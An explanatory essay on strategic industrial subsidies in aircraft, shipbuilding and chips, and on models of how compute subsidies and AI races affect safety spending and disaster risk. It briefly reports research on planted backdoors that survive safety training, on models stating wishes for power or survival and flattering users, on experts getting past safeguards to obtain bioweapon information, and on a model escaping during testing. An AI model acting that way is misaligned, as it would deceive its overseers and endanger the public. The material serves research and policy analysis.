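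By then a new quarrel had started. On 29 June, four days after the EU adopted its extension, the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan package for Airbus, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked the American government to demand the loan's terms, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. On 9 July President Trump accepted a finding that aircraft imports threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Commercial Aircraft, Jet Engines, and Aircraft and Engine Parts* (2026) ordered negotiations instead of tariffs, with a progress report due within 180 days. On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said he still had no details of the loan and that it risked violating the truce. The EU replied that the loan supported a broad research program and was "not launch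 aid for a specific new aircraft program", as Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) reported.

Whether the loan is a subsidy depends on its interest rate, which Greer says he does not know. If the bank charged one percentage point less than a private lender on the full amount, Airbus would save €30 million a year. That is small compared with the $10 billion or more it can cost to develop a new airliner. The loan still endangered a truce covering $11.5 billion of trade, partly because the two governments never agreed on a way to check each other's lending.

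The aircraft record fits the prediction about matching fairly well, although each government matched with whatever kind of support it could most easily defend. It also fits the prediction about market share, because Airbus would probably not have survived its first decades without public money. Airbus's recent lead is weaker evidence, since regulators grounded Boeing's best-selling jet in 2019 after two crashes. The WTO's figures don't help much in estimating the joint loss, because they measure harm to the rival's sales and leave out the gain to airlines. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3% after the 1992 limits on subsidies, so buyers had been getting some of the taxpayers' money through lower prices, as the model predicts.

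### Chinese shipbuilding

Around 2006 the Chinese government set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder. Local governments offered cheap land and quick licences to new yards, and state banks offered cheap credit for equipment and for ship buyers. China's share of the world market rose from roughly a seventh in 2003 to about half by 2009, with most of the gain coming from Japan and South Korea.

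China published no full account of its support for shipyards, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2021), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred it from how the yards behaved. They collected data on orders, output and investment at yards around the world and built a model in which each yard decides whether to enter the industry, how much to invest and how many ships to build. A yard that builds more than its costs seem to justify must be receiving some help, so they treated the otherwise unexplained fall in Chinese yards' costs after 2006 as the subsidy. They then reran the model without it to see what would have happened.

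By one estimate, China gave its shipbuilders more than 500 billion yuan (over $80 billion) in support between 2006 and 2013, and more than half of it went to help new yards open. The support raised Chinese investment in shipbuilding by 140% and China's world market share by more than 40%. About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that yards in other countries would have built. But each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese yards. Most of the waste came from the entry subsidies, which drew in small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand collapsed after 2008.

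The method would overstate the subsidies, and understate their return, if Chinese yards' costs fell after 2006 for some reason that the model omits. But the estimated return would have to be too low by a factor of more than five for the yards' profits to cover the cost of the policy. The calculation also covers only the yards. The extra ships made freight cheaper, which raised China's trade by about 5%, by the same economists' estimate. That is a large benefit for an exporting country, though Chinese exporters shared it with foreign shipowners and customers.

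China's shipbuilding subsidies captured much of the market but little profit, because subsidies can shift profits only in an industry that has high profits, and competition among many yards selling fairly standard ships keeps shipbuilding profits low. Rival countries also responded by rescuing their own yards. In 2015 and 2017, South Korean state banks led packages with about 7 trillion won in new loans for Daewoo Shipbuilding, one of the country's three largest yards. The rescues kept open Korean capacity that Chinese subsidies had made redundant, at the expense of Korean taxpayers. Japan then challenged Korea's support at the WTO.

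### Semiconductors since 2022

Governments had subsidized chipmakers for decades, but a worldwide shortage in 2021 and the growing rivalry between the United States and China led to much larger programs.

| Government | Main recent support for chips |
|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, plus a tax credit on investment (25% at first, 35% from 2026) |
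| China | A third state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024 |
| European Union | A €43 billion target under the Chips Act of 2023, including private money |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, under a plan of November 2024 |
| South Korea | A 33 trillion won package in 2025, largely cheap loans |

The sums are not comparable, because some include loans that companies will repay. It is also hard to tell who was matching whom. The European Commission proposed its law six months before the American one passed, but Congress had by then been debating chip subsidies for more than a year. Both were reacting to the same shortage.

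Profit shifting explains only part of the American program, because the Commerce Department also subsidized foreign firms. It awarded $6.6 billion to Taiwan's TSMC and about $4.7 billion to South Korea's Samsung to bring factories to the United States, as insurance against a blockade or war around Taiwan. Increasing market share has been harder. The EU wanted 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg for which Germany had promised about €10 billion.

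The best evidence of overcapacity concerns older and simpler chips. American officials concluded in December 2025 that China's support for these chips was unreasonable and set a tariff that would start at zero and rise in 2027. The Commerce Department had provisionally offered $750 million to Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, but the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 after subsidized Chinese suppliers drove down the price of its main material. Weak demand from electric car makers also contributed. The most advanced chips, by contrast, were scarce in these years.

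The chip industry also provides some of the best evidence of useful spillovers, which are benefits to companies other than the one subsidized. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that the cost of making a memory chip fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. Companies learned about three times as much from their own production as from a competitor's, and as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that learning was smaller than people commonly believe but that much of it still crossed borders. Because this learning also helps foreign rivals, a subsidy gives domestic companies less of an advantage but benefits the world more.

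### How often do governments match each other?

Case studies tend to cover famous disputes, so counts of ordinary measures are a useful check. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, maintain a database of industrial policies. It holds more than 52,000 measures since 2009, and governments introduced 2.5 times as many measures in 2025 as in an average pre-pandemic year, according to *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2026).

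*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik, Martín and Ruta, 2024) contains the most quoted finding on subsidy matching. When China, the EU or the United States subsidized a product, there was a 74% chance that one of the other two would subsidize the same product within a year.

That 74% figure could arise without any retaliation. Suppose each of the other two economies has a 49% chance of subsidizing a given product in any year, whatever its rivals do. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.51², or 74%. The figure is evidence of retaliation only to the extent that it exceeds the normal rate, and subsidies are very common in the products these governments care about. A shared shock, such as a chip shortage, can also prompt similar policies in several places at once. And a count treats a $1 million grant and a $1 billion grant as equal.

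Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) partly answered these objections in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*. Using 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023, they tested whether a country adds more support for a product after other large exporters of that product have increased theirs. Their regressions control for anything that affects a product in all countries in a given year, which should remove most shared shocks. Up to 2020 the relationship was negative, meaning countries tended to avoid products that others were supporting. It was positive in every six-year window ending in 2021 or later, and it grew stronger over time. They called this "suggestive of a tit-for-tat dynamic".

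This evidence is only suggestive. When rich and poorer countries are analyzed separately, the relationship after 2020 is close to zero in both groups. When measures are separated by motive, the relationship is positive only for those that governments justified by national security or supply chains, and it was stronger for these before 2020 than after. The comparison itself also has a problem. Within a single product and year, all countries face almost the same foreign support, and their totals differ only because each country's own measures are left out. A country that has done less than its peers will therefore seem to face more foreign support, and if it later catches up for its own reasons, this will look like retaliation.

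Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, described a longer sequence among the same three economies, in which subsidies spread quickly from one to another and import restrictions often followed as governments tried to keep out each other's subsidized goods. Measures favouring domestic firms rose from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900 a year in 2022–2024 and did not fall back when the pandemic ended. The aircraft dispute went through the same stages over several decades.

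### Which companies gain most from a subsidy?

Strategic trade theory predicts that subsidies are most valuable in markets where companies earn more than a normal profit. Desai and Hines (2004) tested this in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies* using share prices from 18 November 1997, when the EU announced that it would challenge an American law that let exporters avoid tax on part of their export profits. The announcement gave investors reason to think that the subsidy might end, so the fall in each exporter's share price was a rough measure of what the subsidy was worth to it.

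Share prices fell sharply, most of all for companies whose tax position made the exemption especially valuable. They also fell markedly for exporters with high profit margins, which Desai and Hines took as evidence for the strategic trade models. But part of this pattern may arise because an exemption for profits saves more tax per dollar of sales when margins are higher. Share prices also measure the gain to owners, not to the country, so the result is better evidence of why powerful exporters lobby for subsidies than that their countries should pay for them.

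### When support was worth the money

Industrial policy can be justified even if a country does not beat its rivals. A new industry's costs may start high and fall with experience, but private investors may refuse to fund the early years if competitors will also benefit from what they learn. Solar power is the best recent example. Years of Chinese support, combined with competition in export markets, cut costs quickly. Foreign manufacturers lost heavily, but everyone who buys electricity can benefit. *Do Industrial Policies Increase Trade Competitiveness?* (Huang, Baquie and colleagues, 2025) found suggestive evidence that in solar, wind and electric vehicles, support for an early stage of production was associated with larger export gains in products that use that stage's output.

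Results averaged across all industries are more modest. The IMF linked recent industrial policies to small improvements in targeted sectors, but warned that badly targeted policies could lower productivity across the economy by drawing workers and capital away from better uses. *Shaping Innovation* (Baquié, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no average increase in domestic patent applications over four years, except in sectors with a recognized reason for support, such as infant industries and low-carbon technology.

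Security of supply is harder to value. A chip factory in Arizona or Kumamoto may lose money every year and still be worth having if it keeps hospitals and armies supplied through one crisis. That factory would count as a waste in a calculation like the one for Chinese shipyards. But almost any subsidy can be defended this way. To insure against a shortage, a government needs a reliable source of chips but not the largest share of the market.

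### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI, like airliner manufacturing, has few sellers and very high development costs. In such an industry, a subsidy could shift profit, and the champions have most reason to lobby for one. But a tax break on export profits, like the one Desai and Hines studied, is worth little at first to a developer that makes losses, whereas cheap compute or a loan guarantee helps it immediately.

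Launch aid could cover a third of the cost of a new airliner, while public money is a small part of what the leading American AI developers spend. According to *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025), US federal spending on AI research grew from $2.45 billion in 2021 to an estimated $3.1 billion in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025. A subsidy war in AI would probably have to involve guarantees, export controls and regulatory relief. Government budgets don't fully show such support, and the dispute over the Airbus loan suggests it would be hard to verify. Aaronson also found that most countries cannot match the sums the richest governments have announced, so the United States and China are the most likely to match each other's support, with a few wealthy states such as Saudi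 Arabia joining in.

AI products also change much faster than aircraft. The WTO took 15 years to authorize the first tariffs over Airbus, and the aircraft were still on sale. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a ruling on the same timetable would concern products that had already been replaced. Knowledge also spills over to competitors quickly, because researchers change jobs and other developers can build on published models. As with memory chips, these spillovers weaken the strategic case for a subsidy. They also mean that a subsidy can spread dangerous abilities to other countries, a risk that nobody had to consider when judging support for memory chips or cargo ships.

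The comparison with shipbuilding applies poorly to frontier AI development, which few companies can afford to enter, but better to data centers. Like shipyards, data centers are expensive, slow to build and easy to order in large numbers during a boom. If several governments subsidize them at once and demand is then lower than expected, the price of compute will fall, as the price of ships did. The surplus would be shorter-lived than in shipbuilding, because chips become outdated within a few years, much sooner than dry docks.

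## Does cheaper compute lead to more safety spending?

Subsidized chips and data centers make compute cheaper, and a developer can use cheaper compute to make its model more capable, safer or both. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled this choice for developers who compete for a prize and may cause a disaster. They found that cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if more capable models are only slightly harder to make safe, and more likely if they are much harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the trade-off between compute and safety among the "familiar mechanisms" of AI races.

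### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and an amount Xₛ to improve safety, with these results:

p = B · Xₚᵝ

s = A · Xₛᵅ ÷ pᶿ

Here p is the model's performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how well each kind responds to more compute. If α or β is 0.5, the developer needs four times the compute to get twice the result for that kind of work.

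The remaining term, θ, measures the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is 0, a more capable model is no harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work, and if θ is 2, it cuts them to a quarter. θ can also be negative, and Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

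The developers choose their spending simultaneously. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one whose model performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses d. Because d covers only the developer's own losses, the disaster externality does not affect any developer's choice.

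Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, each developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, so two developers that are each 90% safe give an 81% chance of avoiding disaster. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is 90%. The main version fits cases where a model escapes during testing or someone steals it before release. The other fits better if the danger comes only from the most capable system once it is in use.

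The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues use a computer to search for a Nash equilibrium. The program starts with a guess about each developer's spending, then works out each developer's best response to what the others did in the previous round. It repeats this until no developer's choice changes. The researchers run the search for many combinations of parameter values and accept a claim if it holds in every case they test.

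### When compute gets cheaper for everyone

Putting the first equation into the second shows what extra compute does to safety:

s = (A ÷ Bᶿ) · Xₛᵅ ÷ Xₚ^(θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by k, the safety work multiplies the odds of safety by k^α, and the gain in performance divides them by k^(θβ). Together, these effects multiply the odds by k^(α − θβ), so extra compute improves safety if θ is less than α/β.

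Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with 9 to 1 odds of being safe. If θ is 0, doubling its compute multiplies the odds by about 1.41, and its chance of being safe rises from 90% to about 93%. If θ is 2, doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.71, and the chance falls to about 86%. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 90%.

This calculation keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. Developers in the model can change the split when the price changes, but the threshold is the same. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, a subsidy that lowers the price for everyone makes a disaster more likely.

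Their paper reports how safe the outcome is but not how much developers spend on safety, though the same equations determine both. The table shows the solution for two identical developers when a government pays half of their compute bills. The solution uses the main version of risk, with α and β set at 0.5, d set at 0, and A chosen so that each developer starts out 90% safe.

| | θ = 0, full price | θ = 0, half price | θ = 2, full price | θ = 2, half price |
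|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one developer is safe | 90% | 92.1% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Chance of no disaster | 81% | 84.8% | 81% | 78.3% |
| Developer's own money spent on safety, as % of the prize | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Safety's share of its spending | 17% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Compute used for safety (full price = 100) | 100 | 166 | 100 | 222 |

Safety compute rises in both cases, but the share of spending that goes to safety rises only when disaster becomes more likely. When θ is 0, the subsidy makes disaster less likely, so further safety work is worth less to the developer, and it puts a larger share of its spending into performance. When θ is 2, more capable models are more dangerous. The developer gives safety a larger share of its budget, but competition keeps it from doing enough to offset the added danger.

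When θ is 0, about 11 cents of each subsidy dollar become additional safety compute, valued at the full price. When θ is 2, about 33 cents do, but the outcome is worse. A government that judged its subsidy only by how much safety compute each dollar added would prefer the second result.

Real shares may be well below those in the table. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public should be able to follow. One company's figure for a single week cannot show whether the share changes when compute gets cheaper, but a series of figures from several developers would.

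### When only one developer gets support

A subsidy to one developer also changes how far ahead or behind it is. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, if d is above zero. The prize is fixed, so a developer that is almost certain to win gains little from better performance and can use its cheap compute for safety. If θ is positive, its rivals become safer too. They have little chance of winning but still lose d in a disaster, so they give up performance to reduce the risk.

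Unless θ is low, a smaller subsidy to one developer reduces safety, for much the same reason that a lower price for everyone does. Safety recovers only once the subsidy is large enough to leave the rivals almost no chance of winning.

The equations also imply an exception when θ is 0 and every developer can cause a disaster. In that case, a rival with no hope of winning cannot make itself safer by lowering its performance, and it will never spend more than α × d on safety. However safe the subsidized champion becomes, the rival's remaining risk limits overall safety. Making one company dominant solves the problem only if the others stop building dangerous models or if no model but the winner's can do harm.

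A funder that cannot afford such a large subsidy has to decide whom to help. Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one developer got twice the performance of its rival from the same compute, and a subsidy halved the recipient's price. With a high θ, giving no subsidy was safest, but helping the more productive developer reduced safety less than helping the other one or both. With a moderately high θ, helping only the more productive developer was safest, because it widened that developer's lead and so eased the pressure on it to cut corners.

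When θ is low, the result depends on who can cause a disaster. If every developer can, it is safer to help the less productive one, because helping the more productive one would widen the gap and push the other to spend less on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is safer whenever θ is above −1.

A funder can reliably improve safety by supporting the more cautious developer only when the developers differ greatly. In one set of tests, one developer knew the true value of A, while its rival overestimated it and so believed safety was easier than it was. Only the winner could cause a disaster. Supporting the realistic developer was always safer when the rival was very overconfident, but supporting the rival was sometimes safer when it was only somewhat overconfident.

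A subsidy's effect on safety depends on which developer gets it, because the less careful developer responds more strongly to competition. If the careful one gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the loss. If the less careful one gets it, that developer is under less pressure, and the careful one does not cut its own safety work by much.

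Jensen and colleagues found something similar when caution meant expecting to lose more in a disaster. In one example, one developer's d was twice the other's, and supporting the less cautious developer was safer at every value of θ they plotted. With different productivity values, supporting the more cautious one became safer when θ was high. A government could therefore increase the risk by choosing a champion because it seemed slightly more responsible than the others.

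### When the funder is a government

Subsidies that governments match, as they have their own reasons to do, resemble a cut in the price of compute for every developer. Their effect on safety depends mainly on whether θ is above α/β. A subsidy that no other government matches resembles support for one developer, and its effect depends on its size and on who receives it. Current public support for the leading American developers is probably too small to put their rivals out of contention. A subsidy large enough to do so would also give a rival government the strongest reason to match it.

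Help with exports raises the value of the prize without changing the price of compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, doubling the prize has the same effect as halving both the price of compute and d, the developer's loss from a disaster relative to the prize. Halving d gives the developer less reason to be careful, so export help is worse for safety than the equivalent compute subsidy unless the developer's losses from a disaster grow with its market.

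The funder in Jensen's model wants only to prevent a disaster and can help whichever developer makes the outcome safest, including a foreign one. A government chooses developers mostly by nationality and may care a lot about who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this motive with two countries, where a country receives 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. Jensen's funder behaves as if W were zero. If W is close to 1, a safe defeat is worth almost nothing, and the government may accept a higher risk of disaster to improve its chance of winning.

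A government that wants to win may also keep pushing for performance after its champion has a secure lead, for example because a more capable model has military uses. A very large subsidy then no longer guarantees safety, since Jensen and colleagues' result holds only if performance has no value beyond winning the prize. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders thought the race between companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

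### What one round of spending leaves out

Developers in the model choose once, so none can race ahead and then wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the pattern of behaviour it calls the pacing profile, the firm behind always races. The leader races until its AI model is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. The effect of cheap compute on safety would then depend partly on how long the leader could pause before its rival caught up, which a one-round model cannot show.

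Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of developers fixed, so a subsidy in their model cannot bring in a newcomer or keep a failing company in business. They leave out data and researchers, though a developer short of safety researchers may have little use for more safety compute. They tested their claims at finitely many points, so they call them "robust observations" rather than mathematical results. The claim about identical developers is better supported, because the same threshold follows directly from the equations for that case, at least for the values of α and β used here.

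A more important assumption is that safety depends on the amount of compute used for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that progress in safety research depends on its share of all compute. In the paper's main scenario, a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. If its total compute doubled with the same shares, capability research would go about 41% faster, but safety research would go no faster. Cheaper compute would then leave less time to solve each safety problem before the next model arrived, even though the lab was using twice as much compute for safety.

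Unlike Jensen's model, Gan's includes the compute used to serve customers. A developer can therefore do more safety research without slowing down, by giving its customers less. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, cutting the value of customer services by 11.5% during the period of rapid progress lowers that chance to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, not an estimate, but the comparison shows why it matters how subsidized compute is used. If it all goes to customers, it may add to revenue without directly changing either side of the race.

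### How strong is the safety-performance trade-off?

Nobody has measured θ for the most capable models. The closest evidence comes from Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which measured how much extra compute it takes to correct a given fault as models get larger. In Jensen's model, a developer must increase safety compute in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α) to keep the same odds of safety. If the exponent is below 1, safety compute can grow more slowly than performance compute, and cheaper compute for everyone would improve safety. Canale's exponents relate correction compute to model size, so they correspond to θβ/α when performance compute grows in proportion to size.

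Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of small open models, and ran new experiments on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Fault corrected | Models | Exponent | Change in compute needed when model size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can fool a spam filter | Pythia | 0.60 | +52% |
| False answers | Qwen2.5 | −0.05 | −3% |
| Stated wish for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | +39% |
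| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | +85% |

The first three estimates are clearly below 1. Bringing successful attacks on the spam filter below 10% took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. The result for agreeing with users is uncertain because its range, 0.52 to 1.27, includes 1. These figures support the view that cheaper compute improves safety, at least for faults that developers can see and train away.

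However, the exponents rise among the larger models. For stated wishes, the estimate at 72 billion parameters is 0.99 (range 0.63 to 1.33). If the faults that get harder fastest come to dominate, experiments on small models will underestimate the problem at larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

Hidden faults are a bigger concern. Canale planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived up to 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Whatever the average exponent, more compute for the same training may do little to remove a fault the developer has not found.

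Safety benchmarks give less direct evidence. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models generally acted more safely in long computer tasks, while *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Such comparisons can be fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that seven models seemed to show a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared when they tested 18.

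A lack of correlation does not mean that θ is zero. Developers may do more safety work on their most capable models, and if that work only keeps safety constant, then greater capability must be making safety harder to achieve. Estimating θ requires knowing how much each developer spent on safety, which the benchmarks do not record.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence that safety effort matters. It found that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist attacks, and that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on the effort and resources behind them. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and obtain biological weapons information, but more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. Money can therefore buy at least some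 kinds of protection, which supports the theoretical model's assumption that more safety compute raises the odds of safety.

Researchers often discuss a related quantity, the "safety tax", which is the performance a model loses when a developer makes it safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with two sets of safety training data, in which better safety came with larger losses in general performance. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found only a marginal loss from adding examples of well-behaved AI earlier in training. A low safety tax makes safety work more attractive, but it doesn't show that θ is low, because a method that barely reduces performance today could still fail on a model ten times as capable.

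The compute needed for monitoring may grow in proportion to the compute models use. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the overhead stayed at 20% as models grew and the monitoring worked equally well, the exponent would be 1 and cheaper compute would neither help nor hurt safety. If monitoring more capable models required a growing percentage, a price cut for everyone would make those models less safe.

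### When customers pay for safety

Developers may also spend on safety because their customers want it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. These might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice, which costs the agencies money and damages their reputations. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each customer over the fee. Customers can add their own safety training before they compete for business.

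In this model, safety is profitable when accidents are expensive for customers, training prevents many of them, and the market is large. A provider that bears none of the losses from accidents still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it tends to invest too little because customers keep part of the benefit when they bargain over the fee. Customers would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to invest more, but each negotiates alone.

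Competition among the customers has mixed effects on safety investment. Each invests more than would maximize the industry's profit, because fewer accidents give it an advantage over its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, and a company with less business to protect gains less from safety. Having the option to use a free published model does not change how much anyone invests. If customers switch to one, total investment is generally lower, because they lose the provider's safety work, which benefited them all.

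In Tsoy's model, a subsidy can increase safety training as much as a fine does while reducing what customers spend on it. Suppose that doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents, and that customers do most of this training themselves. The amount they choose is then proportional to the square root of the ratio of the cost of accidents to the price of training. If the government doubles the cost of accidents through fines, customers do 41% more training and spend 41% more on it. If taxpayers instead cover half the price of training, customers also do 41% more, but their own spending falls by 29%.

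The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. As long as customers do some safety training themselves, subsidizing the provider adds nothing to total safety training, because customers cut back by as much as the provider's work is worth to them. Once the provider does so much that customers have stopped, further subsidies to the provider raise the total. Unlike the cheap compute in Jensen's model, these subsidies pay only for safety work, so the government has to be able to distinguish it from other work.

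Audits and minimum standards save public money but can reduce profits. In Tsoy's model they never lower total safety investment, although a very strict standard could make customers stop using the provider's AI model or drive the provider out of the market. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profit, because it makes the provider do safety work that its customers would together have been willing to fund. Tsoy assumes that regulators can enforce these rules perfectly, which makes audits and fines look better than subsidies.

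Making the provider liable for accidents has little effect if it only shifts liability away from customers, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability usually increases safety investment, but only if the provider can prevent most of the accidents it would have to pay for. If many are unavoidable, the extra cost shrinks the market and may reduce investment.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, which customer demand is least likely to reduce. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same chatbot could help someone make a virus, because nearly all the damage would fall on other people. Customer demand could therefore make ordinary products more reliable while leaving the most dangerous abilities poorly tested.

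Jensen's model allows a rough comparison of policies for these larger risks. In the example with two identical developers, if the government leaves the price of compute alone but makes each developer lose an amount equal to half the prize if there is a disaster, each developer's chance of being safe rises from 90% to about 92% when θ is 0, and to about 93% when θ is 2. The compute subsidy helped only when θ was 0. A government that doesn't know θ is therefore more likely to improve safety by making developers lose more in a disaster than by subsidizing their compute, although a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

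## What if support adds a competitor or narrows the leader's lead?

Governments often support a company to add another developer to the race. Support can also bring a company closer to the leader, raise the value of winning or change what a developer loses by waiting. All of these changes affect developers that receive no money.

### How competition wears down precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The term e, for enmity, ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to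 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

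s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
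| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the chance of disaster. With three teams, halving e lowers the chances to 0%, 25% and 32%. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but can make it less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

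When teams know everyone's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's AI has a 40% chance of being safe. A subsidy that adds 0.2 to the second team's skill cuts that chance to 20%, even though the leader's skill hasn't changed. Giving the same subsidy to the leader instead raises the chance from 40% to 60%. Helping the third team changes nothing unless it overtakes the second.

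The only downside of precautions in this model is that they set a team back in the race, so extra money cannot directly make a team safer. Support can still affect safety by changing the teams' skill, the number of teams and perhaps the enmity between them. Staff at two American companies might not care much which of them wins, but two governments that have each spent billions to beat the other probably would.

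### When a country that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, can wait until they understand the technology better. Each country's knowledge grows at random over time. In every period, a country can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

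A simplified example shows why a country might not wait. The country is behind and expects to lose if it waits. A disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of 0.6. If the country uses its inferior technology now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of achieving nothing and losing anyway. Its expected harm is then 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.53, which is less than the 0.6 from waiting, so it acts now. If the harm from losing were only 0.3, acting now would bring an expected harm of 0.32, which is more than the 0.3 from waiting, so the country would wait.

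If the lagging country catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk from a version of the technology it understands better. Helping it catch up can therefore make the race safer, but only if the two countries are very hostile and the lagging one is already capable enough to have a real chance. If they are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology until it catches up, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so helping it makes the race more dangerous.

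The leader may also hurry, because a disaster would harm both countries and deploying early can end the race before its rival causes one. Stafford and colleagues concluded that outsiders could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the lagging country catch up or by helping the leader until its rival gives up. They warned against treating this as general advice and thought that reducing hostility might work better.

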